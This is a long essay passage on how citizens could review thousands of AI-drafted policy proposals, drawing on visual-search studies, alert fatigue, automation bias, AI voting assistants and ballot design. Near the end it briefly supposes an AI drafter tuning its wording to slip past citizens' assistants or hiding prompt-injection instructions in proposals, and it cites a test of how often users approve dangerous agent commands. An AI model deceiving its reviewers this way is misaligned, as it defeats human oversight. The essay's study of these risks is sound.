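Psychologists have studied this with visual searches, in which people look at one image after another and say whether each contains a target. People miss a larger share of the targets when targets are rare, which is called the *low-prevalence effect*. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked people to look for pictures of tools. Participants missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, 16 percent when a tenth did and 30 percent when a hundredth did, according to Kunar, Watson and Taylor-Phillips in *Double Reading Reduces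 Miss Errors in Low Prevalence Search*.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not clearly change. A leading explanation is that people demand more evidence before they call something a target and give up searching sooner. Professional searchers showed the effect about as much as novices. Small studies tended to report the largest effects, so the true effect may be somewhat weaker than the published average.

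The effect seems to occur in hospitals too. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) added 50 breast X-rays with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. About 1 percent of the X-rays they read in that period showed cancer, and they missed 30 percent of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 added X-rays in a single session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12 percent of the cancers. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers that radiologists had missed during normal work. They knew that the later session was an experiment, which may also have affected how they read.

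Even if citizens see a bad proposal now and then, they may overlook one with a kind of fault they rarely see. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time.

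Some misses are slips of the finger. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, found that people who had got used to answering "no" often realised their mistake at once and corrected it if they could. In one experiment by Kunar and colleagues, corrections reduced the misses of people working alone from 15.7 to 7.5 percent when targets were rare, but the same people missed only 0.4 percent when targets were common. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses to drifting attention, which a chance to correct the answer wouldn't fix.

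### Planting faults to keep people alert

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several of the many remedies that have failed, including showing searchers which parts of an image they hadn't looked at, filming them and making them wait before they answered.

They had more success with planted targets. Students searched 250 displays, a tenth of which contained a letter T among Ls. In one version, the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T, and showed the students where the T was after they answered. The students then found more of the real targets, without raising more false alarms. Airports similarly project fake weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags, mainly to train and monitor staff.

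Officials could likewise plant proposals already rejected by informed citizens, and reveal which ones were planted before any objections took effect. But when Becker and colleagues had people search for two different letters, planting one of them mainly helped people find that letter. Planted proposals might therefore teach citizens to spot faults the drafter has made before, but do little to help them spot new ones. They would also take up citizens' reading time.

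### Safety alerts that doctors override

Citizens who rely on fire alarms still have to respond to the warnings. Hospital software gives doctors similar warnings when, for example, two drugs may interact badly, and doctors override most of them. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* reports override rates of 49 to 96 percent across health systems, with a median of 87 percent for drug interactions. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that doctors at one hospital overrode 92 percent of 7,098 alerts, and that rates elsewhere had stayed high for 20 years.

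Doctors are often right to override an alert. At one medical centre, reviewers later judged 92 percent of the alerts clinically insignificant. But *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* warns that doctors who get too many alerts override important ones too.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, examined about 1.6 million alerts sent to 112 clinicians around New York. Clinicians typically accepted about 20 percent of the reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and fewer than 1 percent of the drug alerts. They were 30 percent less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per patient visit. If that held for every extra reminder, acceptance would fall from 20 percent to 14, then to 10, then to 7. They also accepted fewer reminders when more of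 them were repeats about the same patient.

The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, and clinicians did not gradually stop responding to newly introduced reminders. This suggests that uninformative warnings reduce clinicians' responsiveness more than a heavy workload or the passage of time does. The evidence on alert volume is mixed, though. An earlier review that Ancker and colleagues cite found no relation between the number of alerts and the share that doctors overrode. But *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* found that, over 18 months at one hospital, overrides rose more among doctors who received more alerts.

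Even so, campaign groups would probably do better to save their warnings for the proposals that would hurt their members most.

### Approving an AI's work

People who review an AI's output may also trust it too much. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on automated output and discount signs that it is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion from an AI if correcting it took extra effort or if they thought well of AI. Under a triggered veto, objecting always takes more effort than staying silent, and people will think well of a drafter that is nearly always right.

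The bias varies between groups. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public followed wrong AI advice in 9.0 percent of cases and cadets at the US Military Academy in 3.9 percent. Training may explain the gap, though cadets also differ from the public in other ways. The experiment didn't test whether people notice a problem that the AI fails to mention, as citizens would have to if a proposal's summary left out the harm.

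People seem to check more carefully when they have something at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. In the four without it, experts did a task from their own work. Many of the nine used online workers, who earned more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the answers. Citizens are in between, because they have to live with the policy but their vote hardly affects it.

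Programmers who use AI agents face a problem much like that of a citizen with a veto. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user's permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. To test whether they were checking, the company hired 1,053 testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous one. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent when the dangerous request came early in a session to about 5 percent when it came after 50 or more others.

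The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing manual approval with an automated check. But low stakes don't easily explain why testers did worse as the session went on.

Users are much more critical of plans than of permission requests. When Claude asks them to approve a plan, they reject it 39 percent of the time. A plan affects many later steps, while a permission request usually concerns a single command. Citizens might also look harder at a few broad policies than at thousands of detailed rules. However, a programmer who rejects a plan can say what she wants instead, and a citizen with only a veto cannot.

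Experienced users of Claude Code let it run without asking permission more often than new users do, but they also interrupt it more often. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports that in Anthropic's study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let the agent run without asking permission in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. The study also found that new users interrupted the agent in 5 percent of turns and experienced users in about 9 percent. Anthropic sees this as a change of strategy, from approving each action beforehand to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

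The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* plays down the rise, describing experienced users as not intervening much more often. The rise may also exaggerate how closely they watch, because a new user can stop a command by refusing permission, while someone who has turned off permission requests can only interrupt. An interruption may just give the agent new instructions, so the figures don't show whether experienced users catch more of its mistakes.

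### From one reviewer to many citizens

Participants in Kunar and colleagues' experiments spent about a second on each image, so hasty answers probably matter less when citizens review a proposal that takes half an hour to read. Citizens would also seldom learn whether they had missed something, and Caruso and colleagues found that the low-prevalence effect was smaller when people weren't told after each answer whether they were right.

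Without that feedback, people may make the opposite mistake and veto too much. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items that varied gradually between two categories. As one category became rarer, people began to include borderline items in it. Citizens with a very good drafter might similarly start to veto mildly annoying proposals that they would once have accepted.

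The biggest difference is that most of these reviewers worked alone, while a citizen who notices a bad proposal can warn everyone else. Suppose an AI drafter writes 3,000 proposals a year and 30 of them (1 percent) are bad. If one person reads each proposal and misses 10 percent of the bad ones, three go unnoticed. If she misses 40 percent, twelve do. If *n* people read each proposal and each independently misses a share *m* of the bad ones, the share that all *n* miss is *m*ⁿ.

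| Readers per proposal | Bad proposals all of them miss, if each misses 10% | If each misses 40% | If each misses 40% but three proposals fool everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 4.8 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 1.9 | 4 |
| 5 | less than 0.01 | 0.3 | 3.1 |
| 10 | less than 0.01 | less than 0.01 | 3.0 |

Two careful or four careless independent readers per proposal are enough to keep the average number of unnoticed bad proposals below one a year. In the last column, three of the 30 bad proposals are so well disguised that nobody recognises them, and each reader misses a third of the other 27. A single reader misses no more than in the column before, but at least three bad proposals go unnoticed however many people read them.

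Experiments with two readers give some idea of how independent people's misses are. Kunar and colleagues had pairs of people search X-rays for rare targets. Pairs sitting together missed 2.5 percent of targets, compared with 7.5 percent for people working alone. Pairs in separate rooms missed none, compared with 6.5 percent for people working alone. People in separate rooms knew that someone else would check the same images, but they didn't answer noticeably faster, so they don't seem to have left the work to their partners. That might change if each reader had thousands of partners. The study had only 12 pairs of each kind. Becker and colleagues also note an earlier experiment in which adding a second searcher did not reduce the tendency to miss rare targets.

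In *In simple but challenging search tasks, most errors are stochastic* (Wolfe, Hulleman and colleagues, 2024), people searched the same displays twice. In one set, they missed 41 percent of the targets the first time, 36 percent the second time and 20 percent both times. If the misses had been independent, people would have missed about 15 percent both times. Wolfe and colleagues estimate that between a tenth and a third of misses came from something about the display rather than from chance. The last column of the table assumes a quarter, and in that column 20 percent of the bad proposals also get past two readers. In *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, Hulleman, Sergi and Wolfe (2026) trace the repeated misses to targets that are hard to see, which a second person would probably miss too.

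If citizens share habits, such as skipping dull titles or relying on the same summary, they could all miss the same bad proposal much more often than this. Readers with different jobs, interests and news sources would be a better check than a larger number of similar readers.

Extra readers also raise more false alarms. Suppose five people read each proposal, each missing 40 percent of the bad ones and wrongly objecting to 2 percent of the good ones. If one objection triggers a public warning, citizens get about 30 correct warnings a year and 285 mistaken ones, and may soon dismiss them as doctors often dismiss drug alerts. If a warning requires two objections, they get about 27 correct warnings and only 11 mistaken ones. But that rule would fail when only one of the five knows enough to see the harm, such as when a proposal would damage a fishery and only one reader fishes for a living.

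## Could citizens' own AI assistants do the reading?

An AI assistant with a record of its user's job and opinions could read all 3,000 proposals and pick out the few that would damage her fishery. Between 10 and 15 percent of Americans already use chatbots for the simpler task of learning about elections, according to Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters*.

A citizen's assistant could do any of three jobs. A *summariser* explains proposals and answers questions about them, but the citizen still chooses what to read and how to vote. A *flagger* compares every proposal with what it has recorded about her and alerts her to those she would probably reject. A *delegate* casts the veto for her. The summariser saves her the least time. The delegate saves her the most, but it also takes over the most judgement.

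### Summaries that inform and chatbots that persuade

Around the November 2024 election, Ash, Galletta and Opocher, in *BallotBot*, randomly gave each of 1,463 California voters either the state's official voter guide or a chatbot that answered questions from the guide. The guide had 144 pages, with four or five on each proposition.

People with the chatbot answered in-depth questions 18 percent more accurately and 10 percent faster, though they did no better on basic ones. They were about half as likely to be highly confident in a wrong answer, and 73 percent more likely to look up other propositions. A week later, the two groups scored the same on a quiz taken without the guide or the chatbot. The lack of a lasting advantage matters little for a citizen veto, because citizens could use the chatbot while they decide. The chatbot had no clear effect on whether or how people said they had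 voted.

A 10 percent saving in time would do little to help citizens keep up with the number of proposals. If it applied to the whole half hour that a citizen needs for each one, she could judge 53 a year instead of 48.

The Stanford team tested its own AI voter guide with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. People who used it chose candidates closer to their policy preferences than people who used their usual sources. This is a closer measure of correct voting than a quiz score, but the study covered only candidates, and voters don't have to read about 3,000 candidates as they might with policies open to veto.

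A chatbot told to argue for one side can change people's minds. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested this in conversations between voters and AI models in *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*. Most of the conversations were about candidates, but about 500 people discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics, and Scientific American reports that their opinions shifted the most. Smithsonian Magazine puts the average shift at roughly 10 to 14 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

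*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that supplying facts was one of the best predictors of a chatbot's success at persuading people, and that about a third of the effect remained after a month. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effect in real politics is unclear. It could be smaller, because few people would talk to a campaign's chatbot for long, or larger, because people who trust their assistant would not be on their guard.

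BallotBot and the persuasive chatbots used similar technology, and a user can't easily tell which instructions her assistant has. Checking its statements for errors would not be enough, because it can steer her with true facts by leaving out those that support the other side. The chatbots were also most persuasive with people who knew little about politics, and almost everyone knows little about a policy as obscure as a fishing quota.

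### Predicting what a person would reject

A flagger or delegate has to predict its user's opinion of a proposal she has never seen. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) tested such predictions on 267 Brazilians who had chosen between pairs of policies from the programmes of Lula and Jair Bolsonaro, the main candidates in the 2022 presidential election. Gudiño-Rosero trained six language models on half the participants' choices, then used the models to predict the other half's choices from traits such as age, education and political leaning.

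The best model was right 77 percent of the time and the next best 70 percent, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. The models usually did better than a rule assuming that people always prefer the policies of their own side's candidate. All six models were more accurate for left-leaning participants than for conservatives and centrists, and more accurate for graduates than for people without a degree.

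These models were small and are now several generations old. They also had no record of each person's views on other policies, which an assistant could collect. But choosing between two policies is different from deciding whether to veto one, since someone may prefer cheaper medicines to clean energy and still want both.

*Generative AI voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024) compared AI votes with real ones in two settings. In US national elections, the models' choices matched people's own 84.5 percent of the time. In the Swiss town of Aarau, where residents distributed points among local projects competing for public money, the match was 28 percent in a survey before the vote and under 6 percent in the vote itself.

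A veto has only two options, like the American elections, but party loyalty makes votes in those elections easy to predict, and an AI-drafted proposal has no party label. Neither figure is therefore a good forecast for vetoes. The Aarau results suggest that an assistant should ask its user which kinds of project they prefer. Leaving out those preferences reduced the match by 18.1 percent, while leaving out political interests reduced it by only 3.5 percent.

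The errors again affected some people more than others. In the American data, the AI matched left-wing voters more closely and white voters less closely. In Aarau, it did worse for people who wanted projects for the elderly.

### How many flags would a citizen get?

Suppose a citizen would veto 1 percent of 3,000 proposals, or 30, if she studied them all. Her assistant correctly flags 90 percent of these, or 27, and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 2,970, or about 148. She would therefore veto only 27 of the roughly 175 flagged proposals if she studied them.

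That is far better than having no assistant. She has 24 hours a year, enough to study 48 proposals for half an hour each. If she picked them at random from the flagged proposals, she would find about seven to reject each year, compared with about one every two years if she picked from all proposals. Studying every flagged proposal for that long would take 88 hours.

| Share of unwanted proposals flagged | Share of other proposals wrongly flagged | Proposals flagged | Flagged proposals that deserve her veto | Hours to study them all |
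|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 25% | 765 | 23 (3%) | 380 |
| 90% | 5% | 175 | 27 (15%) | 88 |
| 99% | 5% | 178 | 30 (17%) | 89 |
| 90% | 1% | 57 | 27 (48%) | 28 |
| 99% | 1% | 59 | 30 (50%) | 30 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 30 | 27 (90%) | 15 |

An assistant that was right only 75 percent of the time, close to the best model in the Brazilian test, would flag 765 proposals, nearly all of them by mistake. Mistaken flags have the largest effect on her reading time because she would accept 99 proposals for each one she would reject. If the assistant wrongly flagged 1 percent of the acceptable proposals instead of 5 percent, her list would be about 120 proposals shorter. Raising the share of unwanted proposals it catches from 90 to 99 percent would find three more but save her no time. To fit her 24 hours while still catching 27 unwanted proposals, it could wrongly flag no more than 0.7 percent of the acceptable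 ones.

The assistant would be more useful if it ranked proposals by how likely she was to reject them. If its scores for wanted and unwanted proposals formed two bell curves of equal width, an assistant with the original accuracy (90 and 5 percent) would put about 21 of the 30 unwanted proposals in its top 48, all of which she could study in her 24 hours. She would still miss about nine, but she would find three times as many as by picking flagged proposals at random.

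A better drafter would make the flags less useful. If a citizen would reject only one proposal in a thousand, the same assistant would send her about 150 flags a year, and fewer than three would be for proposals she would veto. She might soon dismiss the flags, as doctors dismiss drug alerts.

### Letting the assistant cast the veto

A delegate that objected to everything it flagged would turn mistaken flags into mistaken objections. In the town with the bus line, 500 objections from 10,000 adults block a proposal. If every adult had a delegate that wrongly objected to 5 percent of the proposals its user would accept, a proposal that nobody disliked would collect about 500 mistaken objections and have roughly an even chance of failing. The town could raise the threshold to 1,000, but that would make it even harder for residents who object in person to block anything by themselves.

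Under a ballot veto, 500 scattered mistakes would not defeat a proposal that everyone likes. Mistakes that mostly affect one side would be more serious. Suppose 5,500 residents would reject a proposal and 4,500 would accept it. If the opponents are harder to predict, delegates might misjudge 20 percent of them and only 5 percent of the supporters. The count would then be 4,625 No votes to 5,375 Yes votes, and the proposal would pass against the wishes of the majority, even though the delegates had voted correctly for 87 percent of residents.

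Majumdar and colleagues studied the use of AI delegates only for people who would otherwise not vote. Using survey answers, they identified Aarau voters with low political engagement, little digital skill or little trust in institutions, and removed some of their votes to imitate low turnout. They then replaced the missing votes with AI votes and measured how far this restored the original list of winning projects. AI votes for people with low engagement undid up to 50 percent more of the change in that list than AI votes for people chosen at random.

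How closely AI votes reproduced the original winners depended heavily on the counting method. Cities usually fund the most popular project, then the next, until the money runs out. Aarau used *equal shares*, which divides the budget equally among voters and funds a project if its supporters can pay for it from their shares. When AI votes replaced human ones, the match with the original winners averaged 69.9 percent under equal shares and a similar proportional method, 31.6 percent higher than under the usual method. Part of this advantage arose because equal shares funds more projects, but it was still 22.8 percent when the researchers compared equal numbers of winners.

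*Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (Pournaras, 2025) presents this as a safeguard against AI bias more generally. It would be hard to apply to a citizen veto. Equal shares is stable largely because cheap projects need few supporters, so they keep winning even when some votes change. A Yes-or-No vote on one proposal has no budget to divide and no cheaper project to fund instead. The result would be more relevant if citizens had a fixed budget and chose which of many competing proposals to keep.

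An AI could also help a citizen choose a human delegate. Researchers have proposed this for blockchain organisations, where members often pass their votes to delegates. Language models would infer candidates' values from their past votes and forum posts. Members could then pick a delegate with similar values, and software would monitor how the delegate voted. This would probably be less precise than a personal AI delegate, but members would have a person to question about a vote.

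### Investors are already using AI to vote

JPMorgan's asset management business, which manages more than $7 trillion according to Fortune (2026), has replaced its proxy advisers with an in-house AI system. Gonzalez-Sussman, Berenblat and Cohen (2026) report in *Will Curbs on Proxy Advisors Make Shareholder Votes Less Predictable?* that JPMorgan's staff still make the voting decisions with help from the AI, so the system is closer to a flagger or summariser than to a delegate. Wells Fargo also dropped the proxy adviser ISS and built its own voting platform with technology from Broadridge.

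Votes did not become noticeably more independent that spring. In *Staying Alive*, Carter, Carlock and colleagues compared votes at large US companies in the first half of 2026 with those of 2025. Executive pay packages that ISS opposed received 28 percentage points less support than those it backed, up from 26 points the year before. The gap partly reflects the quality of the packages, but it gives no sign that ISS had lost influence over other investors after two large ones switched to AI.

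AI may give better advice than the advisers it replaces. Bakker, Couvert and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI Proxy Advisor* that companies had higher immediate share returns and better later performance when shareholders' votes agreed with an AI's recommendations. Recommendations from proxy advisers did not seem to add value. Shareholders voted badly partly because they supported management's proposals too often. Citizens who usually let a drafter's proposals through might make the same mistake, and an assistant could point it out. But researchers have no measure like share returns for judging citizens' votes.

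Small investors have shown little interest even in choosing a general voting policy. When the fund company Vanguard offered this choice in a pilot, only 2 percent of eligible investors took it up, according to Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025) in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*. They propose AI representatives that would learn each investor's values from questions and interviews. The less time an investor spent answering, the less accurate her representative would be. If citizens behaved like Vanguard's investors, most would never set up an assistant.

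Another way to deal with too many votes is to cast fewer. In December 2026, the US markets regulator, the SEC, said that investment advisers need not vote on everything their clients own and may abstain or pass the decision to their clients, according to *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients* (Almazora, 2026). A citizen's delegate could likewise leave a question blank when its prediction was uncertain. Under a ballot veto, this would keep its guesses out of the count, consistent with the swing voter's curse, the theory that poorly informed voters can do better by abstaining.

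### Would every assistant miss the same proposals?

If the drafter and the assistants run on the same AI model, the assistants may be least useful on the proposals that matter most. A responsible operator would have the model check its drafts and remove the faults it detected. Any bad proposals that remained would be the ones the model had missed. Assistants built on that model would provide hardly any independent check on these proposals, even if millions of citizens used them, and would probably catch far fewer than 90 percent.

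The usual answer to the risk of manipulation is competition among suppliers. Gudiño-Rosero argues that the large choice of language models reduces this risk because people can switch. Different models should also make different mistakes, so several assistants would rarely all miss the same bad proposal.

The Brazilian results give some reason to doubt that independence. The six models came from five developers, including Meta, OpenAI and a government-backed laboratory in Abu Dhabi, and all of them were less accurate for conservatives, centrists and people without degrees. Perhaps the models were trained on similar text, or perhaps these people's choices were harder to predict from the information available. Either way, switching to another developer's model would not have given a conservative without a degree the same accuracy as a left-leaning graduate.

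Officials could require the drafter and the assistants to use different models and test whether the assistants miss the same proposals. Brand names would not reliably show which model an assistant uses, since many products could run on the same one.

### Checking the assistant

A citizen whose AI assistant flags proposals for her no longer has to check 3,000 proposals herself, but she does have to check the assistant, and people tend to trust automated advice too readily. She can learn how often it raises false alarms by reading the proposals it flags, but that won't show her which ones it missed.

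In the flagging example, the 2,825 or so unflagged proposals include three that she would reject. If she spent her whole 24 hours studying 48 of them, chosen at random, she would have about a 5 percent chance of finding one of the three. Spot checks by individuals are therefore almost useless for measuring misses, but pooled checks would work much better. If a million users each studied one unflagged proposal a year, they would find about 1,000 misses, enough to compare suppliers and to see whether an assistant serves bus passengers as well as drivers.

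She could also test the assistant on proposals she had already judged. If she had studied and rejected 40 old proposals, she could keep those decisions out of its records and count how many of the proposals it flagged. If she disliked only one proposal in a hundred, collecting 40 rejections would take her a long time, so officials would have to give her a selection with more bad ones.

### Who controls the assistant?

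The company that supplies an AI representative can still change what it does, although Fulay and colleagues describe such representatives as incorruptible. Suppose one of the 30 proposals a user would reject benefits the supplier's business. Without lying, the supplier could stop the assistant from flagging it. The assistant would then catch 87 percent of unwanted proposals instead of 90 percent, and few users would notice. If most of the country used the same assistant, the proposal might meet almost no objections.

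Brian Daly, who heads the SEC's investment management division, gave a similar account of proxy advisers in *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting* (2026). He said that after regulators encouraged investors to believe they should vote on everything, a few advisers made a profitable business of telling them how to vote, and gained power over companies without owning shares in them. Daly was arguing for looser voting duties, and the advisers would dispute how much power they have. Still, a duty to review 3,000 proposals would create much the same demand for advice among citizens.

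Drafters could also write for the assistants rather than for people. Gonzalez-Sussman and colleagues advise companies to make their explanations hard for AI tools to misread, which is harmless enough. *AI as the New Proxy Advisor*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, predicts that AI voting advice will reward tactics designed for language models. An AI drafter could go further and test thousands of wordings on the most popular assistants, then publish the one they flagged least. The drafter might also hide instructions to the assistant in the text, an attack known as *prompt injection*. Gudiño-Rosero studied this attack in AI systems that combine people's opinions into a joint statement.

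Having many competing assistants would make this harder, because a wording that got past one might not get past another. Published rules would also help. Syed, Zanker and Silaghi (2026) argue in *Rules Before Oracles* that a system nobody can audit should not choose what people see before a binding vote, however accurate it is, just as nobody should accept a vote count that nobody can check. They propose selecting arguments for voters with a public formula that uses only public records of who endorsed each argument and which arguments answer or support each other, so anyone can repeat the calculation. Voters can adjust the formula for themselves.

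In about 17,000 simulated polls, the arguments this formula selected covered almost as many of the available reasons as any method could have, falling short by about 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1. But when a group flooded the poll with near-identical arguments, coverage fell from 0.81 to 0.34, or to 0.44 with a version of the formula designed to resist flooding. The voters were AI agents, so real people might produce different results.

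A formula that ignores the meaning of the text could choose which arguments to show beside a proposal, but it could not identify proposals that would hurt a fisher. A personal flagger would therefore need rules about content, and the user could write some of them herself, such as "flag anything that changes catch limits in my waters."

An outsider could then test whether the assistant follows its rules. In *Beyond Bias*, Lee and Souther (2026) ran a similar test on the adviser ISS by giving the firm's published guidelines to an AI. The AI reached the same recommendation as ISS on 75 percent of shareholder proposals. The two disagreed more often when the company had disclosed hiring a governance consultant, which may mean that companies had influenced ISS. An auditor could use such disagreements to decide what to examine, but they don't prove bias, since the AI may have applied the guidelines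 badly.

### Does a veto need a person's judgement?

A further objection is that even with a perfectly accurate delegate, nobody has judged the proposal. Pettit's editors can challenge a decision because they have reasons against it, and they share responsibility for what they let through. A citizen whose delegate vetoed a bus route overnight may not be able to give a reason for the veto, and may not know the route was in question.

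How serious this is depends on what the veto is for. If it is meant to make the drafter write what people want, an accurate delegate could work well, because the drafter would still risk a veto even if no citizen had read the proposal. Fulay and colleagues suggest that AI representatives might eventually predict how people would vote if they had much more time and knowledge. Such a prediction would be an estimate of the correct vote, and could be better than the vote a tired citizen would cast herself.

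But nobody can check that estimate against the person's real opinion until she has studied the proposal. People also change their minds when they hear other people's reasons, and Fulay and colleagues accept that whether AI can reproduce the result of a group discussion is an open question. A delegate that relies on old answers may bind the citizen to opinions she no longer holds. The drafter would also learn to write proposals that the delegates accept, even if the people they represent might not.

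The usual reply is that the user can override her delegate. On the voting platform described in *Votiverse* (Macrini, 2026), a direct vote always replaces a delegated one, and people can withdraw a delegation at any time before voting closes. This protects anyone who has noticed a proposal and cares about it, but gives less protection to someone who hasn't noticed it. Macrini leaves open whether easy delegation would make people stop reading altogether.

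A delegate could instead prepare each objection and wait for its user to confirm it. That would keep a person involved, but she might approve them as automatically as Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands. She would probably judge better if she regularly studied some proposals without seeing the assistant's prediction. Half of her 24 hours would be enough for 24 proposals a year, and her decisions would also give the assistant current opinions to learn from.

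## Could the reading be divided so that every proposal gets a real review?

A citizen who studies 24 of 3,000 proposals a year reads less than 1 percent of them, so other people or software must still do nearly all the reading. Governments could shorten her list by capping the ballot, requiring signatures or sending only important proposals to a vote. Or they could keep the whole list and assign each proposal to a different group of citizens, much as courts assign each trial to a different jury.

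### Capping the ballot

California's 1914 ballot had 48 measures, the most ever on a statewide ballot, according to KQED. Voters approved 27 and rejected 21 (Ballotpedia, *California 1914 ballot propositions*), so even a ballot that long did not lead them to reject everything. The totals don't show how many of those decisions were correct. If voters decided 48 questions four times a year, they would need almost 16 years to get through 3,000 proposals, or 75 years with ten questions per ballot.

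A cap therefore leaves most proposals without a vote. If those proposals can't take effect, the operators of an AI drafter have to choose their best ones and drop or postpone the rest. If they take effect anyway, the cap saves citizens work by taking away their veto over those proposals.

Arkansas's limit of three constitutional amendments from the legislature is the stricter kind, because legislators can't change the constitution without a public vote. They may add a fourth if it concerns their own salaries, according to the University of Arkansas Cooperative Extension Service's *Requiring 60% Voter Approval To Change Arkansas Constitution Or Pass State Law*.

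Whoever fills the places on a capped ballot can keep other questions off it. After a 1912 court ruling in Arkansas, citizens could not add an amendment by petition once the legislature had used its three places, according to the Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *Initiatives and Referenda*. The operators of an AI drafter could fill ten places with harmless questions and let everything controversial take effect without a vote.

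### Making objectors collect signatures

A signature threshold lets citizens choose which proposals go to a vote, as opponents of new laws do in Switzerland, and it can greatly shorten the list. Oregonians filed 500 initiatives for the elections from 2010 to 2024, and 32 reached the ballot, going by the yearly figures in Ballotpedia's *Oregon 2026 ballot measures*. In California, 392 of the 2,068 initiatives that officials cleared for signature collection between 1911 and 2020 qualified, according to CalMatters' *A little history lesson*. These petitions supported citizens' own proposals, whereas a veto petition opposes someone else's, but campaigners need the same resources for both.

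Some petitions that fail have little public support. One that would have banned all hunting and fishing in Oregon failed to qualify in July 2026, after polls had shown overwhelming opposition (Nesbitt, *Are we letting Oregon’s initiative process become a playground for political weirdness?*, 2026). But organisers of other Oregon petitions that year blamed a shortage of time, volunteers and money (OPB, *Nearly every proposed Oregon initiative won’t make it onto the November ballot*, 2026). Whether a petition meets the threshold therefore depends on how well it is organised as well as how much support it has.

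A rich group with few committed supporters can evidently reach the signature threshold by paying people to collect signatures. In 2018, two Oregon campaigns each needed 117,578 signatures. Ballotpedia's *Oregon 2018 ballot measures* puts the cost of collecting them at about $179,000 for a measure on abortion and $1.59 million for one on state finances, whose backers hired a petition company.

AI could make signatures much cheaper to collect. If citizens could sign online, a campaign's software could find the people most likely to object, write to each of them and fill in the form. If each vote required 50,000 signatures, a group with $1 million could force four votes at $5 a signature and 400 at 5 cents. Cheap signatures would help people who eat tuna as well as fishing companies, so the signature requirement would favour organised groups less, but it would no longer keep the ballot short.

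Officials could restore the limit by allowing each citizen, say, ten signatures a year. If 300,000 citizens used all of theirs, they could force at most 60 votes, but ten million could force 2,000, so the threshold would have to rise with participation. Officials would also need to check that real people had signed, and only once. Oregon checks petitions by sampling, and officials there must by law assume in the first sample that at least 8 percent of signatures are duplicates.

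### Sorting by importance

Officials could instead put the 150 most important proposals to a vote and let the other 2,850 pass without one. This makes good use of citizens' time if the person who sorts the proposals is competent and has no stake in the outcome.

An AI drafter fails the second condition if its operators want its proposals to pass. Suppose 30 of the 3,000 proposals are bad. An independent sorter might recognise 20 of these and put them on the ballot, but the operators could have the drafter classify all 30 as minor, which would give them control of the agenda without hiding any documents. Citizens would study the 150 proposals on the ballot, find nothing wrong and perhaps conclude that the drafter was excellent.

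Even with honest operators, a drafter would be a poor judge of its own work, because it would classify a harmful proposal as minor if it had missed the harm. Checking a random sample of the minor proposals would help whether or not the operators were honest. If ten of these proposals were bad and reviewers studied a tenth of the total, they would have about a 65 percent chance of finding at least one bad proposal.

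Oregon has an independent commission that sorts ballot measures for a related purpose. Its 11 members choose which measures go to panels of ordinary voters in the state's *Citizens' Initiative Review*. Oregon Legislature's *Chapter 250 — Initiative and Referendum* reserves eight of the commission's seats for former panel members and moderators. The commission must consider a measure's fiscal impact, whether it would amend the constitution and whether there is money for a review. It may not accept money from political committees or from the treasuries of companies or unions.

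### How an Oregon panel works

Oregon tried the review in 2010 and made it permanent in 2011. For each panel, organisers choose 18 to 24 voters at random, balancing the group to resemble the electorate in location, party, voting history and age. The panel meets for three to five consecutive days, at least 24 hours in all, and the commission pays its members.

*Empowering Citizen Deliberation in Direct Democratic Elections*, by Knobloch, Gastil and colleagues, describes the five-day programme from 2012. On Monday, panel members learned about the process and the measure. On Tuesday they heard from the measure's supporters and opponents, and on Wednesday they questioned witnesses of their own choice. On Thursday they heard closing arguments and began drafting their findings, and on Friday they wrote the best arguments for and against. The state printed their one-page statement in the pamphlet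 it mails to voters. At least half of each panel's members said they had arrived undecided.

The panel only advises, so voters still decide. In the town with the bus line, a similar panel would study the route for a week and send every resident a page about it before the vote.

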